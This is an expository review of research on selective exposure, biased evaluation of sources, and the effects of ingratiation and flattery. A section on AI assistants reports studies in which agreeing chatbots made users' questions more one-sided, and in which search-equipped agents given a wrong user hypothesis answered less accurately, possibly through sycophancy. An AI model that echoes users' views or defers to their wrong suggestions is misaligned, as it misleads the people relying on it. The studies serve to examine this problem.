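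By the same calculation, the user should go from 80% sure of the claim to 90% if the source agrees. If it disagrees, she should drop to 63%, even though she now doubts the source. Guess and Coppock's participants similarly gave unwelcome studies poor ratings but still moved a little towards their conclusions. If the user hears from one source on each side, she should end up back at 80%.

### What the calculation leaves unexplained

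A small mistake in applying this reasoning would produce polarization. The drop to 63% already allows for the possibility that the source is useless. If the user first lowers her trust in the source to 34% because it disagreed, and then uses that lower figure to discount what it said, she counts the disagreement against the source twice and ends up 70% sure instead of 63%. If she makes the same mistake with a source that agrees, she ends up 92% sure instead of 90%. After one source of each kind she will be 87% sure, and somebody who began at 20% will have fallen to 13%. They will have moved apart even though neither wanted a particular answer to be true. People may not really make this mistake, and most of the before-and-after comparisons suggest that they don't make it badly enough to move apart.

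The calculation also doesn't cover every finding in this section. It applies when the quality of a source is unknown, but Wason's students knew that his answers were correct. It can't justify misremembering the evidence either.

Motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate because people usually already expect the conclusions they welcome. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this criticism of experiments on political reasoning in 2020. Many of those experiments describe the same method to everyone and vary only whether it led to a politically welcome conclusion, so a difference in ratings could come from what people want or from what they expect. The same is true of the death-penalty studies and of Mahoney's manuscripts. To isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion, an experimenter could take people with no opinion about twists, promise half of them a bonus if twist stories turn out to sell better,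 and then have everyone rate the same article. The bonus would give those people a reason to hope for that result but no new reason to expect it.

A judgment isn't reasonable just because some Bayesian calculation could have produced it. Bullock (2007) argues that Bayes' theorem is consistent with more of the ordinary features of political thinking than many people suppose, and that this makes it a poor standard of rationality. Almost any refusal to listen is consistent with the theorem, given convenient enough assumptions about which sources are good. Lord, Lepper and Preston traced the bias to a simpler failure, which is that people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. A later section compares ways of getting people to consider those possibilities.

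### When the source gains by agreeing

If people trust sources that agree with them, sources have a reason to agree. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) built an economic model of news companies on this idea. Readers in the model are rational and want accurate news, but they can't observe how good a newspaper is. A newspaper risks looking incompetent if it reports something surprising, even when it's true, so newspapers slant their reports towards what readers already believe. This can leave everybody worse off, including the newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Ideology in the News* adds that people who pick like-minded outlets consider them more accurate, so they don't feel they are giving up quality.

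The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what happened. A weather forecaster who told people what they hoped to hear would soon lose their trust, because they would see the weather for themselves. The writer would get some such evidence if she sent out her stories and editors kept rejecting them. But many people who ask for an opinion never find out whether it was right.

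The user's earlier calculation assumed that a useless source agrees half the time, by chance. Suppose instead that a useless source always agrees. A good source agrees 74% of the time, so agreement should *lower* the chance that the source is good, from 50% to 0.74 ÷ 1.74, or about 43%. Agreement counts in a source's favour only if the user thinks that useless sources agree less than 74% of the time.

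Disagreement becomes far more informative because only a good source would disagree. If this source told her the claim was false, her confidence in it should fall from 80% to 31%.

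## Choosing information that agrees with existing beliefs

People often know which side a source is on before they read it. *Selective exposure* is choosing information that agrees with one's beliefs over information that challenges them. Suppose the writer sees two headlines, "Why every story needs a twist" and "Editors are tired of twists". If she usually clicks on headlines like the first, she will mostly read support for her theory, even if she weighs each article fairly.

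*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes the standard experiment. Participants state a view, for example on abortion, or make a decision, such as whether a defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then see the titles or summaries of several articles on the subject, typically half supporting their position and half opposing it, and choose which to read. Participants who choose more supporting than opposing articles show selective exposure.

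Participants can tell from the labels roughly what they will get. A student in Wason's number task who tried 8, 10, 12 could still have been told that the numbers didn't fit the rule, so Hart and colleagues excluded research on that kind of testing from their review.

### Festinger's theory and its critics

The psychologist Leon Festinger explained selective exposure in 1957 with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. Once people have committed to a belief or a decision, evidence against it causes this discomfort, so they look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. In a 1961 experiment by Adams, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose a speech to hear. The great majority chose one that favoured their view.

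Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the early experiments in 1965 and found that they contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. In one of these experiments, which Freedman published that year, participants strongly preferred opposing information (d ≈ −1.5).

Freedman and Sears, who renewed their criticism in 1967, accepted that people mostly hear from their own side, but thought people's circumstances explained this better than their choices did. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* lists education, occupation and social connections among these circumstances. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) still uses their term for the result, *de facto* selective exposure. The writer, for example, might hear about twists all week from a crime writers' group she joined for company.

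*Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* argues that circumstances can't fully explain selective exposure. In its study of Germany's refugee debate, people's political ideology predicted their selective exposure, but the media they used did not. However, this correlation doesn't rule out circumstances, because people with different politics also tend to have different friends and jobs. Experiments are better evidence because everyone chooses from the same balanced list.

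### How strongly people prefer agreement

Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants, divided into 300 separate groups. On average, people preferred agreeing information, with a d of 0.36. The researchers' formula for converting choices into d also works in reverse:

odds of choosing the agreeing article = e^(1.81 × d)

An effect size of d = 0.36 corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1, so a person choosing between one article on each side would pick the agreeing one about 66% of the time (1.92 ÷ 2.92). The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others* gives the figure as 67%. People with no preference would pick the agreeing article half the time, so the tendency is clear, but people still choose the opposing article about a third of the time.

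Results for individual groups also varied widely around the average, from −1.50 to 3.32. The table covers studies that directly compared different conditions or different kinds of people, and gives d for each, with the equivalent share of choices in brackets.

| What differed | When high | When low |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 (69%) | 0.15 (57%) |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 (59%) | 0.53 (72%) |
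| Relevance to the person's values | 0.80 (81%) | 0.33 (65%) |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 (78%) | 0.11 (55%) |
| Quality of the agreeing information | 0.55 (73%) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Quality of the opposing information | 0.38 (67%) | 0.13 (56%) |

The figures for values come from only 12 groups. Across all 300 groups, the difference was smaller (0.51 for issues connected to people's values and 0.24 for other issues).

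Commitment to a view strengthened people's preference for information that agreed with it, while confidence weakened that preference. Commitment means being attached to a view, for instance after putting a lot of work into it or having to justify it. Confidence means being sure that the view, or one's own judgment, is sound. A writer who has finished ten twist stories but couldn't answer a sceptical editor has high commitment and low confidence, so on these figures she would have an especially strong preference for articles that agree with her.

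Confident people had a weaker preference for agreeing sources, the opposite of what the previous section's calculation about trusting sources would suggest. Hart and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid challenges they don't think they can refute. But the result for confidence just missed statistical significance in their more cautious analysis, which allows for real differences between studies. The effects of commitment, values and closed-mindedness were significant in that analysis.

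The effect of commitment fits Festinger's theory, but a large replication did not support another of the theory's predictions. The theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own views will feel more dissonance, and change their attitudes more, if they felt free to refuse. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and reported in 2024 that they found neither effect.

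The quality of the agreeing information may explain most of the pattern in the last row of the table, even though the row seems to show that people avoid good arguments against their views. The quality of agreeing and opposing information nearly always rose and fell together, but Dieter Frey varied the two separately in two experiments published in 1981. These experiments allow four comparisons between strong and weak opposing information. In three of them, people's preference for agreement was slightly weaker when the opposing information was strong.

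As discussed in an earlier section, people may become less open to criticism after a decision either because they have decided or because they can no longer change it. In the few studies in the review that compared reversible and irreversible decisions, people preferred agreement slightly less when they could still change their minds (0.10 against 0.18), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

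### When people choose the other side

People preferred opposing information when it was more useful for something they were about to do. The average d was −0.39, which means they would choose the agreeing article about 33% of the time. When the agreeing information was more useful, the average d was 0.54, which means they would choose the agreeing article about 73% of the time. Usefulness also had the strongest support of any factor in the cautious analysis.

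People preparing for a debate need to know what their opponents will argue, while people who only have to explain their own view can use supporting material. In experiments by Canon in 1964 and Freedman in 1965, all the groups preparing to explain their view preferred agreeing information, and three of the four groups expecting a debate preferred opposing information.

This reversal is less dependable than the average of −0.39 suggests. That average comes from 11 groups, and in four of them people had to prepare a case for the other side on abortion, which they could hardly do without reading that side's arguments. The five groups expecting a debate had an average d of only about −0.1, with each group weighted equally. Expecting a debate seems to remove most of the preference for agreement without reliably reversing it.

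Hart and colleagues treat choosing useful information as a sign that people want to be accurate. That may be too generous to debaters, who can read the other side's arguments only to defeat them. Dolores Albarracín, who led the research with William Hart, gives a better example of wanting to be accurate in the University of Illinois News Bureau release. People who love a house still have it inspected before they buy, because a mistake would be expensive. The writer might similarly read "Editors are tired of twists" before submitting her story, since the article could help her avoid a rejection.

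People may sometimes choose comforting information over information that agrees with their beliefs. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, people who faced a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information. The researchers tentatively think that the wish for reassurance could outweigh the wish to defend an opinion. For example, a patient who distrusts a treatment might start reading articles in its favour once she learns that she may need it.

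### Whether missing studies inflate the average

If researchers published only the experiments that found a preference for agreement, the average of 0.36 would be too high. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each result against its sample size, and small studies with weak results weren't noticeably missing. They also found larger effects in theses and dissertations (1.00) than in journal articles (0.35). They suggest that the long controversy may have encouraged journals to publish null results.

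The comparison with unpublished work is weak evidence, because only seven groups came from theses or dissertations, and four of those appear to come from one master's thesis by Inge Brechan, a co-author of the meta-analysis. The eight groups from other unpublished documents averaged 0.28, slightly below the journal figure. A visual check can also miss bias when results vary this much. Methods developed since 2009 estimate how much selective publication would have raised an average, so applying them to these data would be a better test.

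Hart and colleagues re-analysed their data to check whether they had counted some experiments too many times. Merging related groups reduced the 300 results to 211 but did not change the pattern of moderators.

The evidence is also old, with a median publication year of 1981, and 84% of the groups were university students. A Hungarian review by Kósa cites both the meta-analysis and a 2002 one by D'Alessio and Allen, and reports that researchers have found selective exposure most often on political topics. In Hart and colleagues' data, d was 0.46 for politics and 0.20 for business decisions.

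### News diets and the Facebook experiment

To study choices outside the laboratory, Andrew Guess recorded, with permission, which websites Americans visited in 2015 and 2016 for *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021). Most people had fairly moderate news diets, and those of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by about 65% in 2015 and 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

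This is consistent with the laboratory results. A person may prefer articles that agree with her whenever she has to choose, but get most of her news from a large, mainstream site that she visits for the weather and sport, so her preference has few chances to affect what she reads.

A 2023 study by Ronald Robertson and colleagues compared the news sources Google Search showed people during the American elections of 2018 and 2020 with the sources those people engaged with. The sources they engaged with matched their politics more closely than the ones they were shown, so in that setting users' own choices added to the slant in what they read.

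Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether seeing mostly like-minded content changes people's politics, a Facebook experiment published in 2023 as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They found that most of what American users saw in 2020 came from like-minded friends, pages and groups. During that year's presidential election, they reduced this content by about a third for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 users. These users saw more from people on the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they tested, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

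In the experiment, a moderate change to one feed over about three months had little effect on people's attitudes. Years of like-minded content may still have influenced them, because most users already had firm political views when the experiment began. Political posts were also a small part of their feeds, so removing a third of the like-minded content removed much less than a third of the political arguments they came across each day.

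A larger change in political content did have an effect. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week. This changed some of their factual beliefs and moderated some of their attitudes. Few of them would have chosen to watch that much CNN without the money, so their usual preference is weak evidence of how they would respond to it.

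### Searching with an AI assistant

People also choose information when they word a question for a search engine or an AI assistant. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people what they believed about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

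In another study, 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had chosen their search term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result. Some of the others may not have wanted to admit doing so, but most were probably using Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, as when someone who suspects that coffee is harmful searches for its risks.

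Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning people opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google, the two groups differed in their beliefs on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a similar experiment with answers from ChatGPT, the groups differed by about 0.5 standard deviations on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though each answer acknowledged the opposing view.

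These differences would be smaller in ordinary use, because everyone in the experiments got a one-sided search, while most people write fairly neutral ones. In a further study that was closer to normal searching, people chose a food or drink and wrote their own search terms for it. Without telling them, a custom search engine showed them results about either the benefits or the risks of that food or drink. The groups' beliefs differed by about 0.35 standard deviations. (The paper reports a d of 1.97, but its other figures imply that this is the standard deviation.) Both groups found their results similarly useful and relevant, so they had no obvious sign that they had seen only one side.

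Encouraging people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success. Giving them broader results worked better, both in a search engine and in an AI chatbot. This suggests that many people are willing to consider the other side once they see it, at least on the topics tested, which were caffeine and how thinking changes with age. They might be less willing on abortion. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says that 84% of users would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though fewer may actually press it.

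In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether talking to an AI leads people to ask more one-sided questions than ordinary web search does. In their first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, using either a list of web results or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents. They measured one-sidedness as the share of a participant's questions that favoured their existing view minus the share that went against it.

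| System | Net share of questions favouring the user's view |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5% |
| Neutral chatbot without sources | 15.0% |
| Neutral chatbot with sources | 16.2% |
| Chatbot that agreed with the user | 42.9% |
| Chatbot that disagreed with the user | 12.3% |

Participants asked only three or four questions each, so the gap between web search and the neutral chatbots amounts to about half a question per person. This gap may also overstate the difference between the systems. Web users could select information through the articles they opened as well as how they worded their questions, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with their views and 3.3 that opposed them. Chatbot users received a single summary, with no list of articles to choose from.

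The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, in which the agreeing chatbot had a much larger effect. One reason may be that people accepted what the chatbot offered. One participant, for example, asked for "the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities". Participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as reliably more biased than the neutral one, although they noticed the bias of the chatbot that disagreed with them. The researchers reused the neutral groups from the first experiment instead of assigning new participants to all three kinds of chatbot at the same time, which weakens the comparison.

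More one-sided questions did not always lead to more one-sided opinions. People's attitudes hardly changed after they used web search or a neutral chatbot, and essays from the two groups favoured the writer's own side to the same degree. But chatbot users then rated a new article much more favourably if it agreed with them than if it didn't, and this gap was larger than among web users. After people used the agreeing chatbot, their attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral chatbot just missed statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot didn't reliably make people's questions more balanced, though there were signs that it made their essays more balanced.

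Cues to think more critically may slightly broaden the questions users ask. In an experiment with 146 people, *MetaCues* (2026) compared an ordinary AI search tool with one that added such cues. On a music topic, the cues made people's questions more varied (d = 0.40). The effect only just reached statistical significance, and varied questions can still all favour the same side.

Some AI assistants now run their own searches, so a user's belief can affect which evidence they look for. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave such systems a wrong hypothesis before they searched. The effect varied widely, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points, mostly because the systems gave wrong answers rather than cautious ones. A user's wrong suggestion could have this effect through confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy, and the experiment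 can't separate these causes.

Instructing the systems to look for contrary evidence had mixed results. One model, GLM, became 30.1 points more accurate, though it opened contrary evidence about as often as before. Another, MiniMax, opened it 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

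## How flattery works on the person flattered

Most of the evaluators in the experiments described so far had nothing to gain from being liked. Outside the laboratory, people often praise or agree with somebody because they want something from her. *Ingratiation* is behaviour meant to make oneself liked, usually for gain. The social psychologist Edward Jones wrote an influential book about it in 1964.

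*When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* lists four forms of ingratiation. A student who hopes a writer will recommend him to her editor could praise her story (*other-enhancement*, or flattery), agree with her that editors want a twist (*opinion conformity*), drive her to a reading (*rendering favours*) or make himself seem modest and likeable (*self-presentation*).

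Whether an act is ingratiation depends on the motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car. Ingratiation doesn't have to be dishonest, since a person may really like what they praise. Vonk thinks people often ingratiate themselves without realising it.

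### The ingratiator's dilemma

The more the student needs the recommendation, the more reason he has to praise the story, and the less the writer can learn from his praise. Psychologists call this the *ingratiator's dilemma*. Bayes' rule shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the student likes half of the stories he reads. If he had nothing to gain, he would praise 80% of the stories he liked and 10% of the ones he didn't. The chance that he liked a story he praised would then be:

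0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) = 89%

Now suppose he wants the recommendation, so he praises 95% of the stories he likes and 75% of the ones he doesn't. The chance that he likes a story he has praised falls to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. The writer would have guessed 50% before hearing the praise, so it is very weak evidence.

Some company directors get round the dilemma by making themselves more sincere. Fradera (2016) describes research on directors of large American companies who were about to meet another director they wanted to win over. Before the meeting, they thought about that person in ways that made them like him more. According to Business Psychology, successful flatterers focused on what they had in common with the other person, such as a hometown or a college subject, and avoided thinking about their differences.

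A director who prepares like this may mean every compliment by the time he gives it. But he chose what to think about because he wanted something, so his target can't protect herself just by judging whether he is sincere.

### Praise compared with agreement

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a larger effect on how much they liked him. *Political Skills which Increase Income* (Xodarap, 2014), a forum post about careers, lists Gordon's averages from 69 studies.

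| Tactic | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Praising the other person | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the other person's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or whichever the ingratiator chose | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

Agreement did a little worse than praise. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who flatters is rated higher than about 62% of people who don't, and the average person who agrees is rated higher than about 59% of people who don't. Praise was by far the best tactic with superiors, but agreement worked almost as well between equals. These figures are therefore weak evidence that people generally like praise more than agreement.

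The average for self-presentation combines very different effects. Modesty had an effect of 0.77, apologising for a poor performance 0.59, and self-promotion −0.17. Sedikides and Gregg's argument about tactical modesty assumes that people dislike open boasting, and these results support that assumption.

Ingratiation worked much better in laboratories than in the field, where Xodarap reports that the average effect was negative. In a reply to a reader, Xodarap adds that the setting stopped mattering once Gordon controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was. That makes sense, because colleagues know how a person normally behaves and can tell when he suddenly becomes charming.

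The negative average doesn't prove that flattery backfires at work, since people who are already in trouble with their boss may flatter more. A later meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues, which the same post summarises, found that people who used ingratiation more had somewhat more successful careers (r = 0.23). That correlation is ambiguous too, since people who are doing well may spend more time with their superiors and have more chances to compliment them.

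### Why the person flattered is less suspicious

Gordon also found that people reacted differently to ingratiation depending on whether they were its target or had only observed it. Researchers have studied this difference since at least 1968, when Jones, Stires and colleagues published *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*. In a typical experiment, some participants receive compliments and others watch someone else receive the same ones.

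Vonk published a series of experiments in 2002 on why ingratiation works. ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees* reports that her participants, college students, generally liked the people who complimented them whether or not they thought the compliments were true. *Too Naïve to Lead*, a 2023 paper by Rogers, Sezer and Klein on flattered leaders, cites Vonk's research as evidence that onlookers suspect flatterers of selfish motives more often than the people being flattered do.

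The difference has three obvious explanations. One is vanity, or self-enhancement, which would make targets like whoever helps them think well of themselves. Targets may also want to like people who seem to like them. Or they may think less carefully because they are busy taking part in the conversation, while an onlooker has time to wonder what the flatterer wants.

Vonk attributes the effect of flattery mainly to vanity. She told Reuters Health that flattery works because it feels good, even when people know it may not be entirely accurate. According to her Radboud University page, *Prof. R. Vonk (Roos)*, her work on flattery showed that people's egos were very important, which led her to study self-enhancement and self-deception.

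Her results also suggest that careless thinking isn't the whole explanation. Students who thought a compliment was untrue had evidently thought about it, and they still tended to like the flatterer. But they may not have considered why he said it, so carelessness could still play some part.

The wish to like people who like us is much harder to separate from vanity, because a compliment usually implies both that the recipient is good at something and that the speaker likes her. ISHN lists this wish among the probable influences, along with mood and self-esteem. An experimenter could separate the wish from vanity by having one person praise a writer's story but make clear that he finds her tiresome, and having another say that he likes her but hasn't read the story. If vanity is the main cause, she should like the first person more.

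Self-esteem also matters. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people often don't examine a flatterer's motives because flattery usually matches what they already believe about themselves. This doesn't require vanity, since a writer who thinks her story is good has a reason to believe the student's praise. A friend who hasn't read the story can judge the praise only by what the student stands to gain.

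That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that people with low self-esteem should react to flattery much as onlookers do. In the one-way-mirror experiment, students with negative self-views doubted the praise but still preferred the evaluator who gave it. Low self-esteem probably reduces people's belief in flattery more than it reduces their liking for the flatterer.

What people want also affects what they believe. In *When flattery gets you nowhere*, participants learned that an attractive person had formed a positive impression of them, either freely or under constraint. Single participants thought the impression was genuine in both cases. Participants in a relationship were less likely to believe it was genuine when the person had been under constraint, although this also depended on their self-esteem.

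The single participants had the same information, so they could have drawn the same conclusion. The researchers argue that people need a motive to resist praise, because they normally assume that others mean what they say and like to accept good news about themselves. Someone in a relationship has such a motive, since taking an admirer seriously could threaten the relationship. But the researchers couldn't assign people to be single, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

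Jones thought flatterer and target often cooperate without knowing it. The target enjoys the praise, the flatterer gets what he wants, and neither has much reason to look closely at the exchange. Targets may even enjoy praise they recognise as flattery, or praise from a computer, as the next section discusses.

### Onlookers and envy

Onlookers may dislike a flatterer even when his compliment seems sincere. Chan and Sengupta (2013), in *Observing flattery*, ran four experiments on how people react when someone else receives such a compliment. In the situation they studied, a customer in a shop hears a salesperson compliment another customer on her dress sense (HKUST, 2016).

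*Implicit attitudes* are quick, automatic evaluations that can persist after a person has consciously revised her opinion. Hazlitt's *Seeing People Praised Makes Us Envy and Hate Them* describes an experiment that measured both implicit attitudes and considered opinions. Participants read a note telling somebody, "You are clearly an extremely well-balanced, multi-talented individual." They then rated a store on a nine-point scale within five seconds, and also gave their opinion on paper with no time limit.

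When participants thought the praise was for a fellow student, they felt envious and gave the store much lower quick ratings. With time to reflect, people tended to think well of a sincere flatterer. But PsyPost's *The price of envy* reports that their gut reactions to him were as negative as their reactions to one they had good reason to think insincere.

The comparison between fellow students and other people is the best evidence for envy, because participants who only distrusted the store should have distrusted it equally whoever it praised. A rating made in five seconds could also reflect a passing bad mood, although the researchers asked about mood separately.

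Chan and Sengupta found that envy of the person flattered could also lead observers to act in the flatterer's interests. For example, a customer who envies a woman praised for her dress sense might buy something stylish herself.

The person being flattered and an onlooker can therefore judge the same praise differently, even if they agree about whether it is true. The person being flattered enjoys it, while the onlooker is free to think about the flatterer's motives and may feel slighted. This could matter when hired raters judge an assistant's replies to other people, which a later section examines.

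Onlookers sometimes use flattery to judge the person being flattered. Fortune (2016) described research on newcomers who saw a colleague ingratiate himself with their supervisor. When the newcomers knew little else about the supervisor, they used the ingratiation to form an impression of him. If they had seen him act as though he liked the colleague, they thought well of him for that, and the ingratiation made no difference.

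### Leaders who reward flatterers

Rogers and colleagues studied what people think of leaders who do favours for their flatterers. In their pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore, 72 had seen a colleague flatter their boss. Of those 72, 39% said the flatterer had received a favour, such as a bonus or help with a promotion, and 39% thought the boss hadn't realised the compliments were meant to win favours.

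In the first main experiment, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flattered a senior professor at a conference and then asked him to review her research statement and recommend her to his hiring committee. Half read that he agreed, and half that he refused.

| What the academics judged | He agreed | He refused |
|---|---|---|
| How naive he was (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| Change in their opinion of his competence (−3 to +3) | +0.07 | +0.41 |
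| Change in their opinion of his warmth (−3 to +3) | +1.02 | −0.49 |
| How fair academia is (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.89 |

Rogers and colleagues conclude that leaders lose respect by rewarding flattery, but the experiment is better evidence that leaders gain respect by resisting it. The academics' opinion of the professor's competence hardly changed when he did the favour, and it rose when he refused. The naivety ratings were similar. In a separate study, people gave leaders in general an average naivety rating of 2.36, so the professor who agreed seemed about as naive as other leaders, and the one who refused seemed less so.

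In the second experiment, the researchers told 164 people that they were competing for a $10 bonus by giving a short presentation. Each then read messages in which a rival flattered the experimenter ("You must be really smart!") and asked for tips. Participants who saw the experimenter give the tips thought the experimenter was more naive (d = 0.56) and the laboratory less fair (d = 0.84), and they were less willing to take part in another study with the same person (d = 0.52). They also thought the experimenter was warmer, and no less competent.

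Participants had good reason to object whether or not they cared about flattery, because the experimenter had secretly helped their rival. Both groups in each experiment read about flattery, and only the response to it differed, so the results could partly reflect a dislike of favouritism. Rogers and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment by comparing favours that followed flattery with favours granted for other reasons. They report that onlookers judge whether a leader has fallen for flattery partly by the reason for a favour.

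The added warmth may not last. Participants warmed to leaders they didn't know, such as the professor and the experimenter, but not to established ones. People who have worked under a boss for years are more likely to think about who lost out because of the favour.

Onlookers may also be wrong about what the leader noticed. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people expect a sensible leader to share their suspicion of flatterers, so they conclude that a leader who rewards one has missed the flatterer's motives. But the leader may have recognized those motives and helped anyway, because he enjoyed the praise or found it awkward to refuse. Judging by Vonk's students, many onlookers would also have liked the flatterer if he had flattered them.

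## Flattery that the recipient knows to be insincere

A leader may see what a flatterer wants and still enjoy the compliment. She *notices* flattery if she recognises that the speaker may not mean it. She *discounts* it if she then gives it less weight, for example by trusting the speaker less. It has *no effect* only if she ends up feeling, believing and acting as she would have without it. A person can notice flattery without discounting it, or discount it too little to cancel its effect. She can also discount it so much that the flatterer ends up worse off than if he had said nothing.

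In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta studied people who received plainly insincere flattery. Their research on envious onlookers came later.

### The department-store leaflet

Participants read a leaflet that advertised a new department store and praised the reader's sense of style and eye for fashion. Its writers could not have known how readers dressed, and the store obviously wanted to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognized the leaflet as flattery with a sales motive.

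Participants then evaluated the leaflet and the store. Some had five seconds to answer each question, and the others had no time limit. Chan and Sengupta used the hurried answers to measure implicit attitudes and the unhurried answers to measure *explicit attitudes*, or considered opinions. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, reports that the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. The hurried ratings also predicted how likely people said they were to shop at the store and join its club better than the unhurried ratings did.

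A second experiment tested whether the good impression affected a choice. Participants chose between a coupon for the store that had flattered them and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose straight after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that people's considered opinions had become harder to recall by then, so their automatic ones had more influence.

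If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, the 54% suggests that people's suspicion almost cancelled the flattery at first. The increase to 80% is large but may be imprecise. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, an article about Sengupta's work, describes a study of 55 students that also had a three-day delay. If this was the coupon experiment and each group had about 27 people, the results would be compatible with a true gap of about 2 to 50 percentage points. The article describes the store as fictional, so its claim that people who had read the flattery were also more likely to actually buy from the store must be wrong.

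In a third experiment, participants read unfavourable facts about the store, such as its high prices and limited range of clothes. Their considered opinions of it got worse, but their quick ratings stayed just as high. The researchers conclude that the automatic effect of flattery can withstand later criticism. That may be right, but the five seconds allowed for the quick ratings may also be too short for people to recall the unfavourable facts.

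Chan and Sengupta found that a form of self-affirmation (the subject of a later section) weakened the effect. Participants who wrote about a trait they valued in themselves before reading the leaflet gave the store lower quick ratings than participants who hadn't done the exercise. According to Scientific American, writing about a trait they wanted to change made the flattery more effective.

Self-affirmation narrowed the gap between quick and considered opinions by reducing people's initial liking for the store. Most people had spotted the flattery anyway, so this change did not require them to get better at spotting it. The drop in initial liking is good evidence that the first reaction comes from self-enhancement, because people who have just thought about one of their strengths should need a compliment less.

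### Whether people hold two attitudes at once

In their abstract, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, Chan and Sengupta accept that people correct for insincere flattery, but argue that the favourable first reaction remains alongside the corrected opinion. A shopper would then have two attitudes to the store at once, which psychologists call a *dual attitude*. Which one guided her choice would depend on how much time and thought she gave it.

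A simpler account is that the shopper has only one attitude toward the store. She forms a good impression, then lowers it as she thinks about the store's motive, and the five-second limit makes her answer before she has finished. Swann gave a similar explanation for why hurried people with negative self-views choose praise. The coupon result also fits this account, because after three days she may still like the store but have forgotten why she distrusted it. Which account is right may not matter to her, since her suspicion fades before her good impression in both.

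NTU (2017), a university in Singapore, reports that hurried ratings were the more negative ones in the later experiments on onlookers. This is evidence against the idea that people in a hurry give higher ratings to everything. Time pressure seems to bring out people's first reaction, whether good or bad.

Other research supports using hurried ratings in this way. Psychologists usually measure implicit attitudes indirectly, for example by timing how quickly people sort words into categories. Ranganath, Smith and Nosek (2008), in *Distinguishing automatic and controlled components of attitudes*, compared such tests with several kinds of direct question. Hurried ratings and self-reported gut reactions had more in common with the indirect tests than with ordinary questionnaires. Hurried ratings therefore seem to measure an automatic reaction, although this doesn't show that the reaction persists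 as a separate attitude after a person reconsiders.

Many studies compare an indirect test with a questionnaire, so the two differ in format as well as speed. Béna argues that a gap between such different tasks has no clear interpretation. In 2008, Payne and colleagues attributed part of the gap to differences in format. FORRT's *Why do implicit and explicit attitude tests diverge?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and one failed replication of their work. Chan and Sengupta mostly avoided the difference in format by asking both groups the same questions and changing only the time limit.

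The wider theory of dual attitudes has not done well in replications. In a well-known 2006 experiment described in *Of Two Minds*, Rydell and colleagues presented a man as well behaved while briefly flashing negative words. Participants said they liked him, but an indirect test suggested that they disliked him. Heycke and colleagues tried to repeat this in 2018, and FORRT's *Understanding implicit and explicit attitude change* reports that the flashed words had no such effect on the indirect measures in either of their studies. These failures remove one of the most striking reasons to think that people can hold opposite attitudes to the same person, but they don't refute the leaflet experiments, in which the compliments were clearly visible.

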